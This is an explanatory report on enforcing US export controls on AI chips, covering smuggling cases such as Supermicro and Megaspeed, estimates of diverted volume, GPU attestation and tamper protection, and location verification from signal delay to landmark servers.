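# Anti-Clustering Software and Location Verification for Enforcing AI Chip Export Controls

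## AI chip export controls and what happens after delivery

US export controls on AI chips determine who abroad may receive the most powerful ones. The broad controls date from October 2022 and mainly target China. The government decides whether to allow a sale before it happens, based largely on what the exporter declares about the buyer and the intended use. After delivery, it has few ways to learn where a chip has gone or what its holder does with it.

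Researchers and legislators have proposed two technical remedies. Location verification is any method an outside party uses to check where a chip is. Anti-clustering software is software or firmware (the low-level code that runs on the chip itself) that stops a chip from working with more chips than its licence allows, or with chips the licence doesn't cover. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, already requires monitoring of some overseas customers. A draft rule from March 2026 and the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make tools of this kind compulsory.

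### Chips, clusters and training

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for the calculations used to train and run AI models. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs). The H100 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the B200 and B300 belong to the newer Blackwell generation. Server makers mount several GPUs, often eight, in one machine. A cluster is many AI chips linked by fast connections so that they can work on one task.

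Training large models requires clusters partly because of how much memory it takes. Each of the model's adjustable numbers, or parameters, usually needs roughly 16 bytes to store its value, the latest correction to it, and running averages used to compute later corrections. A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs about 16 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes about 200 of them just to hold this data.

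Time is the larger constraint. An H100 performs at best about 10^15 sixteen-bit operations per second, and in practice perhaps 40% of that. A training run of 10^26 operations would take a single chip almost 8,000 years, while 30,000 chips could finish it in a little over three months. To work together, the chips have to combine their updates to the model after each batch of data, and if the links between them are slow, they spend much of their time waiting. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips at once, so a limit on linking chips would mainly affect training.

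### What a licence controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the export control system. To ship a controlled item, a company applies to BIS for a licence and names the item, buyer, final user and purpose. BIS can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. The rules sort AI chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 16,000.

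The United States has required a licence for the highest-performance chips since 2022 and has by default refused it for China, according to *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks. In January 2026, BIS loosened that default for older models and began to consider sales to China case by case for chips up to the level of the H200. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that this change could permit exports of up to a million chips. Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, were still the main chips in 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025, according to IFP. Deliveries have stayed far below the million-chip ceiling. Erich Grunewald's *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) estimates that only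 about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licences by November.

US export controls still apply to a chip after the first buyer passes it on. They cover exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, any of which can require a licence. If a Californian company sells a server to a cloud firm in Malaysia, sending it there is an export. If the Malaysian firm then ships it to China, that is a re-export. If the firm instead sells it to another company in Malaysia, or changes what it is used for, that is an in-country transfer. In-country transfers are the hardest to notice because the server doesn't cross a border and no customs declaration is filed.

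Until recently, sellers could send advanced chips to much of Southeast Asia without a licence, and an offence occurred only if someone then moved them on. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to or moving within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires a licence where a data centre provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Previously, data centres in third countries could generally rent such power to Chinese customers legally.

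### How a chip goes astray

Diversion is the movement of an exported chip to a place or user its licence does not allow. The term also covers chips that needed no licence for the first export but were then sent to China without one. In a legitimate supply chain, Nvidia sells chips to a server maker, which sells machines to a reseller or cloud company, which may lease, resell or store them. Smugglers usually add a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia, which imports the chips lawfully, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears, as Grunewald described it to Transformer in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shipment may contain a handful of GPUs or 10,000 bound for a single data centre.

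The largest criminal case follows this pattern. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with smuggling AI servers to China. They allege that employees steered $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that could not store or use them, and that brokers then moved most of them to China. Grunewald cites press reports that the recipient was OBON, a Bangkok firm, and points out that so many servers would have drawn over 100 megawatts, when all of Thailand's data centres together have a few hundred. Anyone who compared the order with the buyer's premises could have seen the mismatch.

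Customs officers catch some shipments in transit. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reported that officers seized 72 servers in June whose papers described them as "computer components". In October, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), officers stopped another falsely declared shipment, also passing through Malaysia to another Asian country. Much of the trade moves in smaller shipments. C4ADS (2026) traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million together, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought restricted chips a few at a time within larger contracts.

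Once the chips are in China, dealers have little reason to hide, because selling them there breaks no Chinese law. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stocks implied around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS thought the data patchy and probably unreliable. The final user may not own the hardware. Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents that describe Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, renting banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

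### How many chips

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats the diversion of AI chips to China as indisputable but its exact volume as unknown. The most detailed estimate, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China, and at the top of the range smuggling would have supplied most of it.

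Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. On the export side, it added up the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to account for allegations that may be false and shipments that may never have arrived, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling. It took 25% as the most likely detection rate, partly by analogy with tax evasion, with a range of 10% to 80%. This gave a median of about 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied a plausible number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by a plausible yearly volume for each (204 to 12,000 chips), then added a share for buyers who bypass dealers. This gave about 700,000. The published figure is a weighted blend of the two estimates.

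The range is wide mostly because there is little direct evidence for the detection rate. The Supermicro case and the suspicions about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, also account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. Other estimates are similar. CNAS put the 2024 total at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the ChinaTalk figure starts from the CNAS one and Epoch AI modelled its dealer market on CNAS's.

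Customs records offer a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Trade statistics often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, and the gap does not identify any chip, but it is what one would expect if exporters misdeclared their cargo in Malaysia and importers declared it honestly in China.

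### Nvidia's denials and the Megaspeed audit

For years Nvidia disputed that its chips were being diverted. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in Taiwan in 2025. But on 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) described this as his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling.

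The admission was limited. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that when Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of having lied, he answered that the earlier statements reflected a sincere belief that Megaspeed had not diverted chips. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed to be a diverter, and added that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia's belief at the time of sale does not establish where a chip is now.

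Megaspeed shows how hard it is to find out by ordinary means what happens to chips after delivery. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and rented computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in person, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. Huang told the senators that during Nvidia's own visits, Megaspeed's staff seemingly "did not want us to look at some of the boxes".

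Late in 2025, Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request. Nvidia's staff found about 86,000 chips but could not find the other 50,000. Grunewald reports that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later announced that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it did not publish how many it found there. Megaspeed denies any smuggling, and the criminal investigation remains open. Epoch AI's estimate, which predates Nvidia's revised account, allowed for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

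A physical audit of one customer, backed by a federal investigation, found a shortfall of more than a third, followed by a correction that outsiders cannot check. BIS faces the same difficulty with every large buyer. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

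### Four questions about a delivered chip

An inspector must establish four things to know whether a buyer has kept to a licence, and the technical proposals fall into the same four groups.

Smugglers relabel hardware, so a serial number on a case proves little about what is inside. Attestation is a way to check whether a chip is the one that was sold. The chip produces a signed statement that proves its identity and the firmware it runs. It signs with a device key, a secret cryptographic key built into that one chip.

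Location verification checks where a chip is. In the delay-based version, a trusted machine at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. The test depends on attestation, because otherwise another device near the landmark could answer in the chip's place. CSET judged a system of this type feasible at a real but bearable cost, and recommended pairing it with physical inspections because it mostly produces leads for investigators.

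A chip can be in the building named on its licence and still be linked into a cluster much larger than BIS approved. Anti-clustering software is meant to prevent that, for example by letting a chip exchange data at full speed only with chips on a preset list.

None of these tools alone can show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a GPU in a Singapore server, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. In both cases the chip would be genuine and where it should be, and the cluster could be of a permitted size. Telemetry, the data on status and use that a machine sends to its vendor or operator, can show how heavily a chip is being used but not who is ultimately renting it. An investigator needs customer records, ownership filings and interviews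 to find that out. Megaspeed rented out remote access to its chips, so even a perfect count of all 136,000 would not have shown who was using them. Since November 2026, the user's identity can determine whether a data centre needs a licence.

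## How a chip proves its identity and protects its firmware

US prosecutors allege that the smugglers in the Supermicro case prepared for inspections by setting up non-working replicas of servers they had already sent to China. The replicas carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe the trick and suggest that inspectors use serial numbers only as a first screen, then have a powered-on chip confirm its identity with a cryptographic signature, which a replica can't produce.

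This cryptographic confirmation is called attestation. Nvidia built it for cloud customers who wanted to process private data on rented servers without trusting the servers' owner. Its data-centre GPUs have a confidential computing mode that shields the data from the owner, and attestation lets the customer check the GPU before sending it any data. In export enforcement, the vendor or a government would run the same check.

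### From the factory key to the signed reply

Attestation depends on digital signatures. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that a message came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has changed it since, but cannot use the public key to sign anything. During manufacture, Nvidia permanently burns a different private key into fuses on each GPU's silicon. Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed the process on an H100, because Nvidia publishes few details, and report in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) that only one security processor inside the GPU can read this key.

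A verifier also needs to know that the key belongs to an Nvidia chip, which it confirms through a chain of certificates. Each certificate authenticates a public key and is signed with the next key up. The H100's chain has five certificates, starting with Nvidia's root certificate and followed by those for the chip model, the authority that issues device identities, the individual GPU, and the attestation key that signs the GPU's reports. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, so a tampered driver on the server can't substitute a false one. It also checks with an online Nvidia service whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked, which Nvidia might do if a key leaked.

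When the GPU powers on, a small permanent program in the silicon verifies Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it, and that piece verifies the one after it. This process is called secure boot. The GPU also measures its firmware by computing a hash of each component, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the code. It then derives the attestation key from the secret in its fuses and some of these measurements, so changing the firmware they cover also changes the key.

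The verifier requests a report by sending the GPU a nonce, a random number used only once. The GPU returns the nonce with its measurements (64 records on the H100) and signs the reply with the attestation key. Without the nonce, an owner could record a valid reply in Malaysia, ship the chip to China, and replay the recording whenever a verifier requested a report. Nvidia's verification software returns a specific error if the nonce is wrong. Delay-based location verification measures how long an exchange of this kind takes, and some anti-clustering designs would use similar keys to let chips identify each other.

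The verifier then checks the certificates, the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with the values Nvidia publishes for each approved firmware version. According to Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*, this comparison can run on the company's servers or in a local program. If a measurement doesn't match, the chip fails the check.

Passing the check shows that a GPU is genuine, but the verifier needs a list of sold chips to confirm that it is the right GPU. Suppose a buyer declares 1,000 GPUs but has secretly sold 400. The buyer can't use the remaining 600 to stand in for the missing ones, because each GPU has its own identity and the verifier would count only 600. If the list also linked identities to buyers, the verifier would detect anyone who borrowed another company's chips to pass the check.

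BIS has no such list. Licence applications and export filings record quantities and end users, but they show what companies have shipped over time, not what is in a building now. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central BIS registry of serial numbers and owners. They would like it to cover re-exports too, but doubt that resellers and foreign governments would cooperate everywhere. To use the registry with attestation, BIS would also need Nvidia to match each serial number to a device certificate.

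### Which Nvidia chips support it

Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with the Hopper generation, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the feature for Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Rubin. On the Hopper system that Gu and colleagues studied, confidential computing could be used with only one H100 at a time. On Blackwell, it can cover several GPUs and encrypt the links between them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

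Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, can check a GPU's integrity daily or on demand, but it supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the service. Hopper GPUs can use it without attestation, according to Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide. In December 2025, Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that Blackwell had more attestation features than the older Hopper and Ampere generations, and that Nvidia was examining options for those two.

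This is a serious gap for export enforcement because the H200, which BIS may now license for China, is a Hopper chip. On a Hopper server, Fleet Intelligence has to identify the GPUs through software the owner controls. Gu and colleagues showed that an H100 can produce signed reports, so the limit is not simply a missing key. But they tested the H100 in confidential mode, while Fleet Intelligence's attestation is for machines with that mode off.

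### What a valid report leaves open

Nvidia says attestation proves that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that attestation does not establish where the machine is. An H200 could give an equally valid reply from Singapore or Shenzhen. Attestation also does not identify the owner, because the device key stays the same when someone sells the server.

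The GPU's measurements cover its firmware and configuration, so they don't reveal what job it is running. In confidential mode, the server's main processor can add a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. This might one day let an operator prove that it ran a particular program, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) judges that this use still needs research and development before regulators could rely on it.

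Attestation also requires a chip to be switched on and connected. If a chip doesn't reply, the verifier can't tell whether it has been smuggled, is broken or is unplugged. Remote attestation could have replaced Nvidia's warehouse visits in the Megaspeed audit only if someone had first unpacked and connected the machines.

The whole process depends on the vendor. Nvidia creates the device identities, signs the firmware, publishes the approved measurements and runs the revocation service. Even Intel's attestation service forwards evidence from Nvidia GPUs to Nvidia for checking, and it returns no result if Nvidia's service is unavailable. BIS could run the local verification program itself, but it would still need to trust the root certificate and reference values from Nvidia, a company whose exports it regulates.

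### Why the owner is a harder opponent

Cloud customers use attestation to protect themselves from other people, but in export enforcement the chip's owner may be the one trying to defeat it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a new kind of threat for chip designers. A remote attacker has to work through the machine's network connections, may set off alarms, and can lose access when the operator fixes a flaw. An owner can disconnect the machine, refuse updates, work on it in private for months, and buy spare chips to experiment on.

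The threat model that Gu and colleagues describe for Nvidia's design includes an attacker who controls the server's operating system, installs different firmware or removes the GPU. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package, which they consider difficult and likely to destroy the silicon. Tee and Happel (2026) are less reassured in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, because a location check fails if the owner can copy the device key to another machine. Outside researchers have broken vendor locks or attestation on hardware already on the market, so regulators shouldn't assume that any of these protections will last.

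The danger depends on the attacker's resources and the number of chips. Ansari expects companies trying to avoid the rules to look mainly for flaws in software and firmware, which existing techniques can address. A state could attack the silicon, but it would have to repeat the work on every chip, which Ansari considers economically implausible for thousands of them. Megaspeed's imports averaged about $34,000 per chip, so a physical attack would be worthwhile for a smuggler only if it were fairly cheap and reliable. A flaw shared by every chip of the same model would be more serious, as would sabotage during design or manufacture, which could compromise an entire production run.

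Hardware designers can choose among several levels of protection against tampering. O'Gara and colleagues call hardware *tamper-proof* if tampering with it is beyond the abilities and budget of every relevant attacker, and *tamper-resistant* if it is too costly for some of them. *Tamper-evident* hardware lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that someone has interfered with it. *Tamper-respondent* hardware reacts to interference, for example by erasing its keys when someone opens the enclosure. Ansari argues that regulators can settle for evidence of tampering, much as nuclear inspectors do, if attacks also cost everyone except states more than compliance. But such evidence is useful only if inspectors can visit the chips.

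A tamper-respondent enclosure can also harm honest users. It has to let out the heat of a chip that draws hundreds of watts, and it makes repairs harder. Even if each chip's enclosure averaged only one false alarm per century, a cluster of 30,000 chips would have about 300 a year.

Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by tiny manufacturing differences instead of a stored key. In their test, different parts of the chip race to add one to a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed varies from chip to chip. The vendor would record each GPU's results before sale. Later, a verifier would send a number that determines how the race is set up and compare the result with the record. Using a new number each time would prevent the owner from reusing old answers.

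In a trial on 24 H200s, a single run of the fingerprinting test identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and the better match from two runs was always correct. The sample was small, and the researchers have yet to show that the fingerprints survive transport, ageing and changes in temperature. The test is also slow for a location check. It takes about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who made it run 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel roughly 2,900 kilometres through optical fibre and back.

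### Software, firmware and hardware compared

Designers can put a location check or a cluster limit in a program on the server, in the chip's signed firmware, or in the silicon.

| | Who can alter it | Can the owner go back to an older version? | Can it reach chips already sold? | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host software | The owner | Yes, or remove it entirely | Yes, if the owner installs it | Available now |
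| Signed firmware | The vendor | Yes, unless the chip blocks old versions | Often, if the owner installs it | About a year |
| Hardware | Nobody, short of a physical attack | No | Only by physical modification | Several years |

Owners have the most freedom to interfere with host software. Customers install the Fleet Intelligence agent, which collects data on each server, with full administrator rights, and Nvidia publishes the agent's source code. An owner could therefore stop the agent or run an altered copy. Because of attestation, the altered copy could withhold a report signed by the GPU but could not forge one. It could still forge any reading that the GPU does not sign.

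Firmware is harder to change because secure boot rejects code without Nvidia's signature. But older firmware also has a valid signature, so if Nvidia added a location check in one version, an owner might try to remove it by reinstalling the previous one. A chip can prevent this by storing a minimum version number that can only increase. According to Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, the company does not support downgrading its Hopper server board firmware from version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier for customers who use its Secure AI features. The chip might still accept the older version. A verifier can also reject reports from outdated firmware, but the chip will otherwise keep working.

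*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes firmware as the fastest way to add a hardware-backed control, but warns that a sophisticated physical attack could defeat it by compromising a single point. Firmware control also gives the vendor lasting power over a product it has sold, which is one reason critics call such controls backdoors.

### Updating old chips and waiting for new ones

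Firmware updates are the most promising option for chips already in use. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that an update for delay-based location verification would take about a year. The manufacturer would need to add code to answer the landmark servers and make sure that each chip had a unique secret key in secure storage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that where a chip lacks suitable hardware, some protections could be added during temporary physical access or at the data-centre level.

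All of these options need the owner's cooperation. A cloud company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia has a reason to install an update, but someone running smuggled chips in China can decline it.

Researchers have proposed two main approaches to building new hardware that would be harder to evade. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each chip, so that an attacker could not defeat the control at one point. Ansari reports that 10,000 blocks of under 40,000 transistors each would take up less than 1% of an H100, but suspects that this leaves too little room for protection against physical attacks. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate processor that enforces the rules. One enclosure is easier to strengthen than thousands of exposed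 blocks, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody has published a measurement of how much it would slow the chip down.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a robust chip identity would take one to three years and tamper-proof chips one to five. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread enough. On that timeline, if work began in January 2027, the chips would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

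Normal replacement of old chips would help. O'Gara and colleagues assume a working life of around three years, but buyers who can't legally get newer chips may keep theirs longer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) expects chips that predate attestation to remain in use for a substantial period even if every new chip has to include it. Manufacturers also continue to sell chips without the stronger protections, so each year of delay adds more chips that only software or firmware measures can cover.

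## Finding a chip's location from signal delay

A signed reply shows which chip sent it, and the time the reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne applied this idea to export controls in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They concluded that chip companies could add this check fairly cheaply and probably without new hardware.

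Most anti-smuggling work only requires confirming that a chip is outside China, and a quick reply from the chip to one well-placed server can be enough to do that. Finding a chip that could be anywhere in the world is harder, and IAPS does not claim to have solved that problem.

### From reply time to distance

As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, the exchange between the chip and a landmark server runs as follows:

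1. The chip and the landmark set up an encrypted connection over the internet.
2. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts its clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back.
4. The landmark stops its clock and checks the signature.

The number the landmark sends has to be unpredictable. If the chip's owner could guess it, they could have the chip sign it early and send the reply before the number arrived, which would make the chip appear closer to the landmark than it is. The landmark can time the exchange with its own clock, so the chip doesn't need a trustworthy one.

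Suppose the whole exchange takes time T, the chip spends p of that time on processing, mainly signing, and signals travel at speed v. The messages then spend T − p travelling there and back, which limits the distance d between the chip and the landmark:

d ≤ v × (T − p) / 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. The true distance to a chip is almost always shorter than the maximum calculated from the signal delay, because cables don't run straight and network equipment delays messages.

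If a chip replies to a landmark in Singapore in 4 ms, and the verifier uses the vacuum speed of light (300 km per ms) and subtracts nothing for signing, the chip is at most 300 × 4 / 2 = 600 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 ms, and the verifier can rule it out without knowing anything about the cables in between. But the 600 km circle also includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra, so the verifier couldn't detect a move from Singapore to Malaysia from this reply, and such a move may need its own licence.

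The vacuum speed is the safest choice because no signal can travel faster, but it gives a looser limit. IAPS used the fibre speed and real network measurements in an example. A message between data centres in Tokyo and Osaka took 4.665 ms each way, so a chip in Tokyo would be shown to be within 933 km of a landmark in Osaka, which rules out China. A message from Shanghai to Osaka took 24.24 ms, which gives a limit of 4,848 km, so the landmark could not rule out China for a chip that replied from Shanghai.

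At the vacuum speed, the Tokyo chip's limit grows to about 1,400 km, just enough to reach Shanghai, so the measurement could no longer rule out Shanghai even for an honest chip. After some experiments with real measurements, IAPS suspected this would happen often, perhaps in more than half of cases. Using the fibre speed avoids many of these failures, but is safe only if the owner has no faster route, such as a radio or laser link. IAPS thinks a determined adversary might build one, though converting the signal between fibre and radio would use up some of the time saved.

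Signing time creates a similar trade-off. The verifier can safely subtract only the shortest time the chip could take to sign. If it subtracts 1 ms and the owner gets the chip to sign in 0.5 ms, for example by running it faster than its rated speed, the distance limit is 75 km too short, assuming the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. Tee and Happel add that an owner can hide extra distance if processing time varies between replies.

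A full attestation is much too slow and variable to locate a chip by timing it. *EnclaveX* (2026), a study of confidential computing for AI, timed 100 attestations that each covered a server's main processor and its H200. They took 1.16 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03 seconds. Light can travel about 4,500 km and back in 0.03 seconds, so the variation alone could hide a move from Singapore to Shenzhen. A practical system would have to finish the attestation first and then time a much shorter signed reply.

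That shorter reply must still come from the GPU. Most AI chips can't run the exchange with a landmark themselves, so the server's main processor handles it. An implementation outline with no named author, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, warns that this processor should only pass on the GPU's signed messages and must not be able to copy the GPU's credentials, since it could otherwise answer in the GPU's place.

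### Sites near a border

Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so replies to a landmark there must arrive much sooner. The table shows the longest a reply can take, including signing, and still rule out a forbidden location.

| Landmark | Place to rule out | Distance | Time limit at vacuum speed | Time limit at fibre speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 17.3 ms | 26 ms |
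| Hanoi | Nanning, a city in southern China | 330 km | 2.2 ms | 3.3 ms |
| Hanoi | The Chinese border | 140 km | 0.9 ms | 1.4 ms |
| Gdansk | Kaliningrad | 100 km | 0.7 ms | 1.0 ms |

A chip in Singapore could lose about 17 ms to detours, congestion and signing and still pass. In Hanoi, those delays would have to total less than a millisecond if distance is calculated using the speed of light in a vacuum. Ordinary connections can be much slower than the physical minimum. The messages between Tokyo and Osaka took 9.3 ms there and back, although the cities are only about 400 km apart and light in a vacuum would have needed less than 3 ms. If a chip that really was in Hanoi took 3 ms to reply, the test would show only that it was within 450 km of the landmark, an area that includes Nanning in China. A useful landmark would have to be in Hanoi and have a very direct connection to the data centre.

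IAPS gives the example of a Russian company that runs chips in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, and pretends they are about 100 km away in Gdansk, Poland. A registry of each chip's expected location would make this harder, because the company would need chips registered in or near Gdansk rather than somewhere distant like Canada. The unsigned outline *Location Verification for AI Chips* also recommends extra landmarks in Taiwan and near the border between the two Koreas.

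### Why a slow reply proves nothing

An owner can easily delay a reply by holding it back or sending it on a longer route, but can't make it travel faster than light. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near, as long as nobody has copied its key. A slow reply doesn't establish where the chip is, because it could come from Shenzhen or from Singapore over a poor connection.

Replies are often slow even when nobody deliberately delays them, because internet traffic follows commercial agreements between networks, which don't always favour the shortest route. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km through several European cities, although the direct distance is about 7,500 km. It also found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took 356 ms on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine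 times as far from Seoul. At the fibre speed, a 356 ms round trip shows only that the chip is within 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a reply that slow doesn't narrow down the chip's location.

Congestion changes from moment to moment and can only add time, so a landmark can reduce its effect by sending about 20 messages in a row and using the fastest reply. Repetition doesn't help when every message takes the same detour. In countries with less developed networks, for example, internet providers may send domestic traffic abroad and back.

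Regulators could set a maximum reply time for each site and treat any chip that exceeds it as unverified. O'Gara and colleagues suggest also assuming that a chip is in a forbidden place whenever the measurements can't rule that out. This gives honest owners a reason to improve their connections and prevents chips from passing by deliberately delaying replies. According to AI Frontiers, an artificially slow reply would produce a suspiciously large area of possible locations, which could alert regulators.

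But an honest owner with a bad connection would look equally suspicious. The unsigned outline recommends flagging a chip only if poor results continue for hours or days. IAPS suggests also comparing each chip's reply times with its own past record, since a sudden change could mean that someone has moved it. The change could also mean that the data centre has switched internet providers, so it would justify an investigation but not prove diversion.

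Some location systems try to be more precise by estimating how far a message probably travelled, instead of how far it could have travelled. These estimates are easier to manipulate, because if the owner delays replies to some landmarks more than others, the system may place the chip somewhere it isn't. IAPS cites experiments from 2010 in which attackers added delay to shift a machine's apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of avoiding detection. Added delay can't mislead a system based on the physical limit in this way, because it only makes the circle larger.

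An owner can also reduce delay by leasing dark fibre, which is unused optical cable, as a private line that avoids the congestion and detours of ordinary traffic. Signals still can't travel faster than light does in fibre, but a distant chip can use the line to meet a time limit that regulators have relaxed to accommodate ordinary connections. Suppose regulators find that chips that really are in Gdansk often take 3 ms to reply, and so accept anything up to 3 ms. A chip in Kaliningrad with a private line could reply in little more than 1 ms and pass.

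IAPS roughly estimates that leasing such a private line would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. A cluster of 1,000 chips would cost $34 million at the average price of Megaspeed's chips, about $34,000 each, so the lease would hardly discourage a large smuggler. Investigators might still notice the line by tracing the route of the messages or asking network operators for their records.

### Combining and placing landmarks

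One landmark can only place a chip inside a circle. If several landmarks time the same chip, it must be where all their circles overlap. Suppose the chip that replied to Singapore in 4 ms also replies to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur in 1 ms. The chip must be within 150 km of Kuala Lumpur, which rules out Singapore, about 310 km away. The smaller circle lies inside the larger one, so the Singapore reply is useful only as a check on the Kuala Lumpur landmark. Where no landmark is close, the overlap of several large circles can narrow the area considerably.

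O'Gara and colleagues review more elaborate ways to combine measurements. Some systems use past measurements to calculate how likely the machine is to be in each place. Another system chooses three landmarks that form a small triangle around the claimed location and tests whether the machine is inside it. Peiyao Sheng and colleagues (2024) developed a method that still works when some landmarks report false times.

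These methods usually need calibration. In the scheme that the unsigned outline adapts from Sheng and colleagues, landmarks at known distances first time messages to each other. The system then sets a maximum distance for each reply time, drawing a curve that about 95% of the measured pairs fall below. This makes the circles smaller, but the other 5% or so of pairs were farther apart than the curve allows, so a chip with a similarly fast connection could appear closer than it is. Network conditions also change, so the operators would have to keep updating the curve.

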